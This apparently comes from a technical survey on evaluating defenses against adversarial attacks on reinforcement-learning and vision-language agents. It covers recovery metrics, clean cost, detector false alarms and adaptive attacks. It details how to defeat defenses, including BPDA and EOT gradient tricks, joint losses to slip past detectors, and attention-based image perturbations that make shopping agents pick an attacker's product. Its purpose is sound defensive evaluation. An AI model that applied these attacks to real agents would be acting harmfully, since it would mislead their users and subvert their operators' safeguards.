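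The defense, if there is one, stays on throughout. This is realistic, because an operator wouldn't know when the attack had ended.

Agents without a learned memory may still receive a few earlier frames as part of their input. A typical Atari agent receives four frames at a time, so an attack on every fourth frame leaves one altered frame in every input.

### What the timing of an attack changes

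Zhang and colleagues ran these schedules on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with budgets from 0 to 0.12. The table gives nAUC, the normalized area under the curve of return against budget. The attack widens the gap between what the agent's memory predicts and what the agent infers from the new image.

| Frames attacked | Dreamer | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE | Dreamer-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
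| Every frame | 0.585 | 0.607 | 0.513 | 0.505 |
| First half | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Second half | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.803 | 0.783 |
| Every 2nd | 0.803 | 0.804 | 0.773 | 0.757 |
| Every 4th | 0.950 | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.926 |
| Every 6th | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.942 | 0.946 |

Attacking every fourth frame did far less than a quarter of the damage of attacking every frame. With random noise on every sixth frame, Dreamer's nAUC was 0.966, which can serve as a baseline for an undisturbed agent. Attacking every frame lowered the nAUC by 0.381 from that baseline, while attacking every fourth frame lowered it by only 0.016, about 4% as much. The clean frames in between may correct the agent's memory, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but the tasks may also tolerate small errors, so that the return drops only when errors build up.

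This attack was the strongest of the five in only 4 of the benchmark's 80 agent-task pairs. A stronger attack on the same schedule would probably do more damage.

All four agents did worse when the attack came in the first half than when it came in the second. Dreamer lost 0.218 when attacked in the first half and 0.164 when attacked in the second. If the attack does the same damage in either half while it is running, the difference of 0.054 is what Dreamer lost after the first-half attack stopped, about a quarter of the 0.218. For Dreamer-InfoNCE, the difference is 0.117.

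Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that persist in memory, but there are other possible explanations. The start of an episode may be harder, for example if a robot has to find its balance before it can walk. An attack in the second half may also push a robot off balance so close to the end of the episode that the fall doesn't lower the return.

Zhang and colleagues rank the agents' recovery by their first-half results, but much of the loss in those results probably occurs during the attack. R2-Dreamer has the best result both in the first-half test and under constant attack, so it may lead because it suffers less damage, not because it recovers faster.

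Damage can also last in agents that have no memory. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) made a single tiny change to the state of a simulated system. In one example, they tilted a walking robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start. After about 50 steps, the robot's movements had diverged significantly from those in a run without the tilt, and its total reward diverged too. Its policy, trained with SAC, had no memory for the change to corrupt.

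In the walker and cheetah tasks, such differences grew exponentially for all three kinds of agent studied: SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. With Dreamer V3 on Walker Walk, the difference doubled roughly every four steps at first. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole, SAC and TD3 returned to the same path. Dreamer V3 did not, but its rewards still converged because it kept moving within a high-reward region. Evaluators should therefore judge recovery by reward, not by whether the agent returns to the exact path it would have followed.

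### Recovery time, greatest loss and total loss

*How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) defines three measures of what happens after an attack. It studies a cellular base station that learns by trial and error how to divide radio bandwidth among users, and a jammer that makes some transmissions fail.

- Recovery time runs from the end of the attack until performance is back at its normal level.
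- Greatest loss is the largest gap below normal during that time.
- Total loss is the sum of all the gaps during that time.

Take an agent that normally earns 10 points per second, but only 2 under attack. After the attack stops, its rewards are:

| Second after the attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Gap below normal | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

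The recovery time is 4 seconds, the greatest loss is 8 points and the total loss is 16. If the evaluator counts a reward of 9 as close enough to normal, the recovery time falls to 3 seconds, but the total loss only falls to 15. Shi and colleagues consider total loss the most robust of the three, because a long stretch of tiny losses or a single extreme value affects it less.

Their own results show how recovery time can mislead. When the jammer could block one of 11 bands at a time, recovery took 1,197 time slots after random jamming and 1,038 after attacks by a jammer that had learned which band to block. But the total loss was higher with the learned jammer, at 736 compared with 507.

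Rewards are noisy, so evaluators often smooth them, and smoothing can make the damage appear to last longer. If the evaluator plots the invented agent's reward averaged over the past four seconds, the curve doesn't reach 10 until the eighth second. The recovery time becomes 7 seconds and the total loss becomes 28, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

Shi and colleagues used a running average over the past 1,000 slots. Even if the base station had returned to normal in the first slot after the attack, this average would have taken 1,000 slots to catch up, and the total loss would have been about 500 times the greatest loss. In all 15 of their results for 11 bands, the reported total is within 4% of that figure, so most of the measured loss after the attack comes from the averaging. Running many episodes and averaging across them at each time step is safer.

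The base station also differs from a Dreamer agent because it keeps learning during the attack and afterward has to unlearn what it learned from the jamming. A trained Dreamer agent's weights stay fixed during a test, so it only has to correct its current estimate.

Because rewards change over the course of an episode, the best reference for the normal level is the same time step in unattacked runs with the same seeds. For a defended agent, those runs should have the defense switched on. Otherwise, a defense that slightly lowers performance without an attack would make the agent look as if it never recovered. If an episode ends before the agent recovers, the evaluator should report the recovery time as longer than the time that was left, because dropping such episodes from the average would remove the worst cases.

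### When the defense has a memory of its own

JPEG compression and median filtering treat each frame separately, so the attack stops affecting their output as soon as the frames are clean. A denoiser that uses past observations has more evidence about the true state, which can help a lot during an attack, but it adds a second memory that the attack can corrupt.

A simple filter shows both effects. Suppose its output is 80% of its previous output plus 20% of the new observation. If the attacker shifts a single frame by 1, the output shifts by 0.2 and then drifts back. Shifting every frame for a long time makes the output wrong by almost 1. After that attack stops, the output is still wrong by 0.8 on the first clean frame and by 0.33 on the fifth. Without the filter, the agent's input would be correct from the first clean frame.

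*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) uses a diffusion denoiser to estimate the current state from the altered observation, the agent's last action and the denoiser's own earlier estimates, so an error in one estimate can carry into the next. Such models are usually trained with the true past states as input, which makes this problem worse because the denoiser won't have those states when deployed. Yang and Xu instead trained it to produce several estimates in a row, each conditioned on the ones before. For Hopper, training on six steps worked about as well as training on more.

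In one test, random noise cut a Hopper agent's score from 95.7 to 25.9, and the denoiser brought it back to 85.9, for a recovery score of 0.86. Against an attacker who picked whichever of 20 random perturbations changed the action most, the denoiser raised the score only from 9.9 to 38.3, for a recovery score of 0.33. The perturbations continued throughout the episode, so these results don't measure how quickly the denoiser returns to normal after an attack stops.

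A denoiser of this kind may also need an accurate starting point. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that a straightforward use of DMBP relied on true initial states and performed poorly when observations had an unknown offset. An attack that begins on the first frame could therefore do more lasting damage than one that begins later. CaDiff, the denoiser in *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025), may have the same weakness because it also builds each estimate on the previous one.

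The detect-and-denoise defense of Xiong and colleagues limits the problem because it changes an observation only when its detector reports an anomaly. But the detector is a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier frames, so an attack could leave it in a state where it keeps flagging clean observations.

Another option is to discard bad frames. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), a simulated driving agent ignores badly corrupted images and relies on its world model's predictions instead. Those predictions gradually drift from the true state, so the agent realigns its memory when it accepts an image again. The defense decides whether to reject an image by reconstructing it with a blank memory and checking whether the error is unusually large. Using a blank memory is sensible because a detector that compares each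 image with the memory's prediction can't distinguish a false image from a clean one that contradicts a corrupted memory, so it might keep rejecting clean images long after the attack.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested corruptions such as glare and blocked views, not deliberate attacks. For all the methods they compared, corrupting more of the images generally did more harm than corrupting them more strongly.

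### What to log

An evaluator can't tell from the return alone whether a defense shortened or prolonged the damage. In a simulator, the evaluator can feed the true observations to a second copy of the defense and of the agent's memory. This clean copy follows the same episode and receives the same actions as the attacked one. A separate clean episode would be a worse comparison because the two episodes can reach different states even when both memories are accurate.

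| What is still abnormal after the attack | Where the damage probably remains |
|---|---|
| The defense's output differs from the clean copy's | The defense's memory |
| The outputs match, but the agent's memory differs | The agent's memory |
| Both match, but the reward stays low | The environment: a fallen robot, a dropped object |

At every step, the log should contain the reward, whether the attack was active, whether the defense intervened, and the true, altered and defended observations. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) includes part of this, the distance between true and altered states before and after purification. Zhang and colleagues also record the agent's memory, its action, its estimate of future reward, and the gap between what the memory predicts and what the agent infers from the new image. A false image or a corrupted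 memory can widen this gap, and the record of which frames the attacker changed helps distinguish the two causes.

To test the diagnosis, the evaluator can rerun the episode and replace the defense's memory with the clean copy's when the attack stops. If the total loss falls, the defense's memory was prolonging the damage. Doing the same with the agent's memory shows how much of the loss came from that memory.

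The evaluator can also compute separate recovery scores for the attack and the period after it, using only the rewards from each. A score of 0.6 during the attack and −0.3 afterward would mean that the defense helped during the attack but then delayed the agent's return to normal.

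## Counting what a defense costs when nobody attacks

All the scores so far come from episodes with an attack. Most of a deployed agent's work involves no attack, but the defense still runs. It has nothing to restore in clean observations, so it usually either leaves the agent's performance unchanged or lowers it.

### Clean cost

The clean cost is the undefended agent's performance on clean observations minus the defended agent's performance on the same observations. For a task scored by accuracy, the unit is percentage points. A negative clean cost means the agent did better with the defense, often by chance.

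The recovery score leaves out how well the defended agent performs when nobody attacks, so it can favor a defense that lowers that performance a lot. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests several defenses on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The results below are for questions about text in photographs, with an attack budget of 4/255. JPEG-DL is a trainable version of JPEG compression. DiffCAP, the paper's own purifier, adds noise only until the model's internal description of the image stops changing much.

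| Defense | Clean accuracy | Clean cost | Accuracy under attack | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | | 0.0% | |
| JPEG-DL | 34.6% | 2.5 | 21.1% | 0.57 |
| DiffPure | 20.9% | 16.2 | 22.2% | 0.60 |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 8.8 | 28.9% | 0.78 |

DiffPure has a slightly better recovery score than JPEG-DL, but its clean cost is more than six times as high.

Which defense is better depends on how often attacks happen. If K is the clean cost and G is the accuracy the defense restores under attack, the defense raises average accuracy only when the attacked share of images exceeds

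K / (K + G)

That share is 11% for JPEG-DL, 23% for DiffCAP and 42% for DiffPure. DiffPure does better than JPEG-DL only if more than 93% of the images are attacked. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, G is multiplied by ten, and DiffPure is worth using once about 7% of images are attacked.

Zhang and colleagues list clean performance only for undefended agents, so we can't tell from their recovery scores how much JPEG compression or median filtering lowers performance when there is no attack. The drop could be considerable on Cartpole Balance, where a filter can smear the pole.

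### Detail that the task needs

*AgenticPure*, the test protocol that Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, measures how much a defense lowers an unattacked agent's performance on two tasks. In the shopping task, the agent receives a 960 × 540 pixel web page with a search term and five product cards, and has to pick the product that matches the term. In the other, it answers questions about text in photographs.

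Diffusion models usually work at a fixed image size, in this case 256 × 256 pixels. The official version of Divide-and-Conquer, the purifier that adds more noise where the model's attention is highest, therefore shrinks every image to that size. A letter 12 pixels wide on the shop page would end up about 3 pixels wide, too small to read. Lin and colleagues instead cut the full-size image into overlapping tiles, purified each tile and blended the edges. They ran both versions with DC-4, which shortens Divide-and-Conquer from 200 denoising steps to four. The table shows how many points the agent loses with each version when nobody attacks, with 95% intervals.

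| DC-4 applied to | Text in photographs | Shop pages |
|---|---|---|
| The shrunken image | 35.7 (29.5 to 42.0) | 16.5 (11.3 to 22.0) |
| Full-size tiles | 4.0 (0.5 to 7.6) | 3.0 (−0.3 to 6.5) |

These results come from 250 questions and 200 pages that Lin and colleagues also used to choose settings. On 1,000 new questions, the losses were somewhat larger, at 41.5 points for the shrunken image and 5.9 for the tiles.

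Tiling was less successful with a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Shrinking lowered that model's score on text by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than DC-4 did at full size, so even the full-size version lowered it by about 26 points. The loss without an attack depends on the defense, agent and task together, so an operator who changes the model has to measure it again.

Lin and colleagues tested which parts of an image account for the loss in performance by purifying only some regions. On shop pages, purifying just the product photos lowered performance 1.05 times as much as purifying the whole page (0.95 to 1.16), while purifying everything else lowered it by 0.8 points (−0.3 to 1.9). The text task gave a similar result. However, the attacker targets the same regions. An attack limited to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of images, compared with 5% for an attack on an equal area without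 text, so a purifier that spared the letters to avoid the loss would leave the attack in place.

### Combining several random draws

Because a diffusion purifier's noise is random, the agent may answer correctly after one run on an image, or draw, and wrongly after the next. The evaluator needs a rule for turning several draws into one score, and Lin and colleagues use three:

- Averaging the scores of the separate draws estimates how an agent would do if it purified each image once.
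- Voting gives the agent's most common answer over all the draws.
- Averaging the model's numerical ratings of the possible answers, and then choosing the highest, gives one answer that also reflects how strongly the model preferred it.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the agent gets it right after 70% of draws. The first rule gives it a score of about 0.7, but a vote over 20 draws is right about 95% of the time. Voting lowers the score on a question that the agent gets right after only 30% of draws. Voting reduces the score lost on clean images when the purifier damages many of them slightly, so that most draws still give the right answer.

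With no attack, DC-4 lowered the score on text by 10.8 points (6.9 to 14.9) when averaging the scores of four draws, and by 4.0 points when the same purifier was used with a vote over 20. The original 200-step version lowered it by 11.4 points, also averaged over four draws, so under the same rule the two versions differ by only 0.6 points (−1.5 to 2.6). Comparing the 11.4 with the 4.0 would make the shortened version seem to preserve text much better, because those two figures use different rules.

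Lin and colleagues fix the rule for each defense and task before the attack test, choosing the rule with the highest clean accuracy. The measured loss in clean accuracy applies only if the operator uses the same rule.

### Comparing defenses at matched clean cost

A purifier can look impressive next to JPEG compression just because the tester chose a mild JPEG setting. Stronger compression removes more of the perturbation but also damages clean images more. Comparing defenses at the same loss of clean accuracy limits this problem. The tester measures how much the purifier lowers clean accuracy, runs each simple alternative at a range of strengths, and picks the strongest setting that lowers it no more than the purifier does. The tester then compares robust accuracy.

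DC-4 lowers the score on shop pages by 3.0 points. The matched settings were JPEG at quality 60, quantization to three bits, and random noise with a standard deviation of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

The grey-box attacker in this test doesn't know the defense and changes the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent choose it. Websites often shrink and recompress uploaded photos, so Lin and colleagues optimized three perturbations per page to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. Five others were smooth patterns that weren't hardened this way. The smooth patterns made the agent choose the attacker's product on 41 of 60 pages before web processing, but on only 2 afterward. The hardened perturbations succeeded on 37 pages before processing and 31 afterward.

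The table gives robust accuracy against the hardened perturbations, before web processing. On each page, accuracy for each defense is measured against whichever of the three perturbations works best against it.

| Defense | Clean cost | Robust accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 85.0% (76.7 to 92.5) |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) |
| Three-bit quantization | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) |
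| Random noise, 8 | 2.5 | 33.8% (22.9 to 45.0) |
| JPEG, quality 10 (not matched) | 7.5 | 68.3% (56.7 to 80.0) |

DC-4 leads the best matched alternative by 45.0 points (30.8 to 55.8). Without a defense, the agent chose the attacker's product on 37 of the 60 pages, so it was right on at most 38% of them, and the matched alternatives may have restored very little. The lead held on 273 new pages, where robust accuracy against the worst of all eight perturbations was 83.2% with DC-4 and at most 44.0% with the matched alternatives. On the second model, robust accuracy against the hardened perturbations was 78.3% with DC-4 and at most 28.3% with the alternatives. An attacker who knows about DC-4 cuts its robust accuracy to 57.5%.

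The match is only approximate, because one page out of 200 is worth half a point and the interval for DC-4's clean cost runs from −0.3 to 6.5 points. If its true cost were 4.0 points, random noise of 24 would also qualify, and that setting kept 48.3%. But the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact match, because even JPEG at quality 10, with more than twice DC-4's clean cost, stayed well below 85%.

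Lin and colleagues' precise rule is to take the setting that lowers clean performance the most within the limit, but that setting isn't always the most robust. JPEG at quality 75 lowered clean performance by a measured 4.0 points and kept 31.7%, so with a limit of 4.0 the rule would choose it over quality 60, which lowered clean performance less and kept more. Taking the most robust setting within the limit would be safer.

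A weak attack can hide the difference between defenses. On the same pages, JPEG and blur kept 28.3% to 31.7% against the hardened perturbations, but 95.0% to 96.7% against an earlier, unhardened attack with a budget of 8/255, which leaves a purifier almost nothing to improve. The range of JPEG qualities that a perturbation is built to survive also matters. On photographs with text, at a budget of 8/255, JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% against perturbations built for qualities from 60 to 95. Adding a perturbation built for qualities from 10 to 95 cut that to 57.1%, although the attacker still didn't know which defense the agent used. DC-4 kept 87.6% (82.0 to 92.6) with the extra perturbation included.

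Matching defenses on clean accuracy can also test whether a complicated part of a defense helps. SSNI is a purifier that estimates how much noise each image needs. On shop pages, a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy was 18.3 points more robust than SSNI (8.3 to 30.0), because SSNI's estimate barely rose on attacked photos. Removing Divide-and-Conquer's attention map from DC-4 made no clear difference.

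Adding more noise doesn't always increase robustness. As Lin and colleagues raised a fixed noise level from 0.1 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, the loss in clean accuracy grew from 1.0 to 4.0, 7.0 and 15.5 points. Robust accuracy against the hardened perturbations rose from 51.7% to 83.3% and 88.3%, then fell to 83.3%. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported a similar pattern for small-image classifiers, where heavy noise lowered clean accuracy so much that robust accuracy fell with it.

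Defenses can lower clean return much more in control tasks. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested vector quantization, which replaces each observation with the nearest one from a stored set. It lowered the clean return of the four-legged robot Ant by 30%, from 6,859 to 4,785, even though the agent had trained with it. Against a learned adversary that ignored the defense, the defended agent earned 4,569, compared with −962 for the undefended agent. The recovery score is 0.71, and the loss of clean return accounts for about nine tenths of the shortfall from 1.

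Rounding each sensor reading separately lost only 316 points of clean return but left the agent with a return of 899 under the same attack. Vector quantization lost 2,074 points of clean return, so the two defenses aren't matched. A fair test would coarsen the rounding until it lost nearly as much clean return, and then compare the two under attack.

### Delay per decision

On a shop page, one draw takes 1.05 seconds with DC-4 and 45.57 seconds with the original 200-step version, both on Nvidia H100 processors. The two versions reduce performance by the same amount when nobody attacks, and their robust accuracies are close, at 85.0% for DC-4 and 86.7% for the original, so the extra 196 steps seem to add little benefit.

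The delay that matters is the time per decision, which includes all the draws. On shop pages, the agent combines four draws. If they run one after another, they take about 4 seconds with DC-4 and about 3 minutes with the original. On photographs with text, one DC-4 draw takes 1.41 seconds and a vote over 20 draws takes 28 seconds. An operator who can wait for only one draw should therefore expect to lose around 11 points when nobody attacks, rather than 4. Running the draws in parallel shortens the wait but uses just as much computing.

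Return in a simulator normally doesn't reflect the delay a defense adds, because the simulated world pauses while the defense runs. A real robot keeps moving. If it makes 20 decisions per second, a purifier that takes 1.05 seconds delays it by 21 decisions. To measure the effect, the evaluator can keep the simulator running during purification while the robot repeats its last action. On clean episodes run this way, the drop in return from adding the defense includes the effect of the delay.

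Simple transformations of sensor readings are much faster. In experiments by Luu and colleagues, 50 Ant episodes took 91 seconds without a defense, 92.5 with a learned denoiser and 109.5 with vector quantization. If each episode lasted 1,000 steps, vector quantization added about 0.4 milliseconds per step.

### False alarms

A detector adds another kind of clean cost when it flags a harmless observation. The rate per observation can look small while the rate per task is high, because an agent reads many things in the course of a task. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless items and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n items is

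1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

*WAInjectBench* (2025) measures false alarms from detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the content an agent reads. One detector wrongly flagged 2.48% of text segments. Pages average 6.7 segments, so it would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages.

Errors are often not independent, so counting stopped tasks directly is better. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) did this for detectors that check the data an agent's tools return. On one benchmark, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. It flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, so a test on ordinary text would not have revealed the problem.

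A low attack success rate, like a recovery score, doesn't show how a defense behaves when nobody attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a detector retrained on pages with malicious pop-ups. Retraining cut the attack success rate from 91.5% to 0% on one web agent and from 87.0% to 0% on another. But when the pop-ups contained legitimate notices, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on the first agent and 76.7% on the second. The detector had apparently learned to react to pop-ups in general.

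Using a stronger model as the detector doesn't remove the trade-off. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 flagged 19% to 28% of harmless pages. Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but had a lower overall detection score. Checking 1,000 pages with the frontier models cost $19 to $181. Evaluators can also compare detectors after adjusting their thresholds so that each stops the same share of harmless tasks.

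The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If it stops the task, the whole task fails, while cleaning one observation may do little damage. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) found that robot policies lost less clean performance when an attack-related feature inside the model was suppressed only after an alarm than when it was suppressed constantly.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested the robot model OpenVLA with a defense that acts after an alarm. When there was no attack, the model's success rate averaged 68% over four suites of tasks, both with and without the defense. Each average comes from 400 episodes, so the test could easily have missed a true drop of five percentage points.

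## Building an attack that takes the defense into account

A non-adaptive test measures how well a defense works against an attacker who ignores it. The tester has to build a new attack to find out what an informed attacker could do. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say that an attacker builds an adaptive attack after the defender has settled every detail of the defense. The attacker may use all of those details and is restricted only by the threat model, which may set a perturbation budget, for example. If the defender later changes the defense, the tester has to adapt the attack again.

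The work has four parts:

1. List everything that happens between the raw observation and the action.
2. Treat the defense and the agent as one function.
3. Choose a loss that measures what the attacker wants.
4. Maximize that loss through the whole function, within the budget.

### Treating the defense and the agent as one function

The list should include steps that a short description of a defense often omits, such as resizing, rounding to whole pixel values, drawing random noise, combining several draws into one answer, and whatever happens after a detector flags an input. The defense's code is a better source for these steps than a written description. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined Mixup Inference, a defense that blends each image with other images before classifying it. The Mixup Inference paper described its adaptive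 attack in two different ways, and the code showed that the developers had run the weaker one.

Suppose w is the processing that a website applies to an uploaded photo, d is the defense, r stands for the defense's random draws, and π is the agent. The attacker's target is then

F(x, r) = π(d(w(x), r))

The budget still applies to the raw observation x, because that is what the attacker can change. If the agent has a memory, F also depends on the memory's current contents. The attacker needs the defended agent's memory, which can differ from an undefended agent's in the same episode.

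Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient ascent through the complete defense and adding complications only if that fails, because a simple attack's failures are easier to diagnose. They also found that complicated defenses often depend on one or two components, so attacking only those can be simpler and more effective.

### Choosing the loss

A higher loss should always mean that the attacker is closer to the goal, but some published attacks have used losses that don't meet this requirement. One defense in the 2020 study has a separate detector for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Its developers attacked it by maximizing the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and the attack raises the scores to 11 and 9. The loss has tripled, but the defense still classifies the picture as a cat. Tramèr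 and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time, and raised its score while lowering the leading score until the wrong class led.

Sometimes the attacker can't express the goal directly. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, the paper that introduced PRAC, attack agents that shop by clicking on a screenshot. The attacker wants a click on one product but doesn't know where on the page it will appear, so there are no fixed coordinates to aim for. PRAC therefore targets the model's attention scores, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word of output. Its loss is

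L = average of log(attention on the attacker's photo / attention on the whole screenshot)

The average covers the output words that draw most on the image and the parts of the network that attend to it. Attention is only a proxy, so Seip and Hein checked it against the agent's choices. On Qwen3-VL, the attack raised the photo's share of the model's attention to the screenshot from 7.3% to 20.4%, and the agent chose the product in 94.0% of runs, up from 20.5%. They also picked the final version of each photo by how often the agent chose its product over others that the optimization hadn't used, rather than by the photo's loss.

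For a control agent, the attacker wants a low return, and losses computed at a single step are only proxies for that return. A tester should try several of these losses and keep the one that lowers the return most. Attacks planned over a whole episode can target the return directly.

### The attack loop

With the function and the loss in place, the attack on one observation is a modified version of PGD:

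```
x' = x plus a random change within the budget
repeat K times:
    repeat n times:
        draw new random numbers r
        run the real defense and agent on x' and compute the loss
        compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x'
    g  = average of the n gradients
    x' = x' + α · sign(g)
    move any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value
test x' on the real defense with new random numbers
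```

A defense with no randomness needs only one gradient per step, so n is 1. The hard part is usually getting the gradient, which may take too much memory to compute, may not exist, or may change with every random draw.

### Exact gradients through a long purifier

Every step of a diffusion purifier is differentiable, so an exact gradient exists, but computing it with ordinary backpropagation requires storing each layer's outputs. A purifier with 100 denoising steps runs a large network 100 times, and the intermediate results may not fit in memory.

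Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use but takes more computing time. On the forward pass, the program saves only the image at the start of each denoising step. On the backward pass, it starts with the last step, reruns the network from the saved image, computes that step's gradient, discards the intermediate results and moves on to the step before. This needs memory for about one network run plus 100 images, but the purifier has to run forward a second time. The rerun has to use the same random noise as the original run, or the gradient will be for a different purification.

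In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked the purifier DiffPure in this way, using 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws per step. This requires 4,000 gradients per image, each through 100 denoising steps, for a total of 400,000 network runs before counting the reruns and backward passes. Requiring this much computation to attack does not in itself make a defense robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

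A very long computation can also produce a gradient that is exact but useless, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps together. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

Some defenses with this problem search for the closest image of a permitted kind. The attacker can get around the search by considering only permitted images. The attacker sets x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces images that the defense d leaves unchanged, and then optimizes z. Since d(h(z)) = h(z), the gradient doesn't have to pass through the search.

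Defense-GAN replaces a picture of a handwritten digit with the closest match it can find among the images a generator can make. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images that the generator could make. A perfect search would have returned these unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search was imperfect and altered them, so the attack failed. A different attack, which approximated the gradient, succeeded 45% of the time.

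### Replacing a step that has no useful gradient

Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, runs the real defense forward but computes the gradient as if a smooth function g, similar to d, had taken its place. Many input defenses return an image close to the one they receive, so the simplest choice is g(x) = x:

∇ₓ L(π(d(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(π(z)), evaluated at z = d(x)

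In other words, the attacker computes the agent's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original one.

Three-bit quantization rounds a pixel value of 125 down to 109. The true gradient is zero because a tiny change to 125 leaves the output at 109, so an attacker who follows it never changes the pixel. With BPDA, the attacker learns that the agent's loss would rise if the 109 were higher, and raises the pixel in steps of 2. At 127 the output is still 109, but at 129 it jumps to 146, and the attacker computes the next gradient at 146.

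The forward pass has to use the real defense, because otherwise the attacker optimizes against the substitute. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became completely ineffective against one defense and many times weaker against another.

An attacker can sometimes use a closer substitute for the defense than g(x) = x. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced the abrupt switches from 0 to 1 with gradual ramps on the backward pass. But a closer substitute doesn't always make the attack stronger. The ME-Net defense discards random pixels and then reconstructs the image. Tramèr and colleagues approximated only the reconstruction step and used exact gradients for the rest. They expected this to work better, but the attack was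 slightly weaker than one that treated the whole process as g(x) = x.

### Averaging over random draws

When a defense is random, one gradient describes one draw, and the agent will face a different one. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, maximizes the average loss over draws instead:

∇ₓ E_r[L(F(x, r))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(F(x, rᵢ))

The attacker draws the defense's random numbers n times and averages the resulting gradients. The parts that differ between draws mostly cancel out, and the part they share remains. Averaging over 40 independent draws reduces the random part of the gradient to about a sixth of its size in a single draw.

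The original evaluation of ME-Net used BPDA with many restarts, but computed each gradient from only one random draw. When Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack on small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the model kept 35% accuracy. Averaging 40 gradients per step cut this to 15%. Restarts didn't make up for the lack of averaging, because each one followed equally unreliable gradients.

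The attack also has to do its averaging at each step. Mixup Inference's developers ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at each step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same model without the defense had 42.5% accuracy, so almost all of the defense's apparent benefit was gone.

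Some agents take a majority vote over their answers on several purified copies of the input, so an attack has to succeed on most of the copies. Voting can help the attacker, because a perturbation that produces the same wrong answer on 70% of copies on average wins the vote far more than 70% of the time.

### Getting past a detector

If a defense includes a detector, the attacker has to mislead the agent without setting off the alarm. A joint loss combines the two aims:

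J(x′) = L(F(x′)) − λ · max(0, s(x′) − τ)

The detector raises an alarm when its anomaly score s exceeds the threshold τ. The penalty is zero below the threshold, so the attacker doesn't use any of the budget to look more normal than necessary. The weight λ needs tuning because the detector catches the attack if λ is too small, and the perturbation does little harm if it is too large. Tramèr and colleagues advise against adding such terms unless the attack needs them.

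In one case studied by Tramèr and colleagues, a defense first classifies the image and then asks a detector for the chosen class whether the image looks genuine. The developers' adaptive attack wasted much of its budget because it raised the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, when only the chosen class's detector can reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues picked a target class, made the classifier choose it by a small margin, and used the rest of the budget to raise that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

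They also recommend imitating a clean input. The attacker picks a clean image from another class and adjusts the attacked image until the two produce similar activations in one of the network's inner layers. Against an agent, the attacker could imitate a clean observation that would lead the agent to take the action the attacker wants.

An attacker can target the detect-and-denoise defense of Xiong and colleagues in two ways. The attacker can stay below the detection threshold, so that the agent receives the altered observation directly, or trigger the detector on purpose with a perturbation that still misleads the agent after denoising. A tester should try both and report the lower return. If an alarm stops the task, an attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent can do so just by triggering the alarm.

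### Searching with queries

Some defenses have gradients that exist but predict almost nothing. k-Winners Take All, another defense in the 2020 study, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. A small change to the input changes which values survive, so the output jumps around. The attacker can then estimate the direction from the outputs alone:

g ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ uᵢ · [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ

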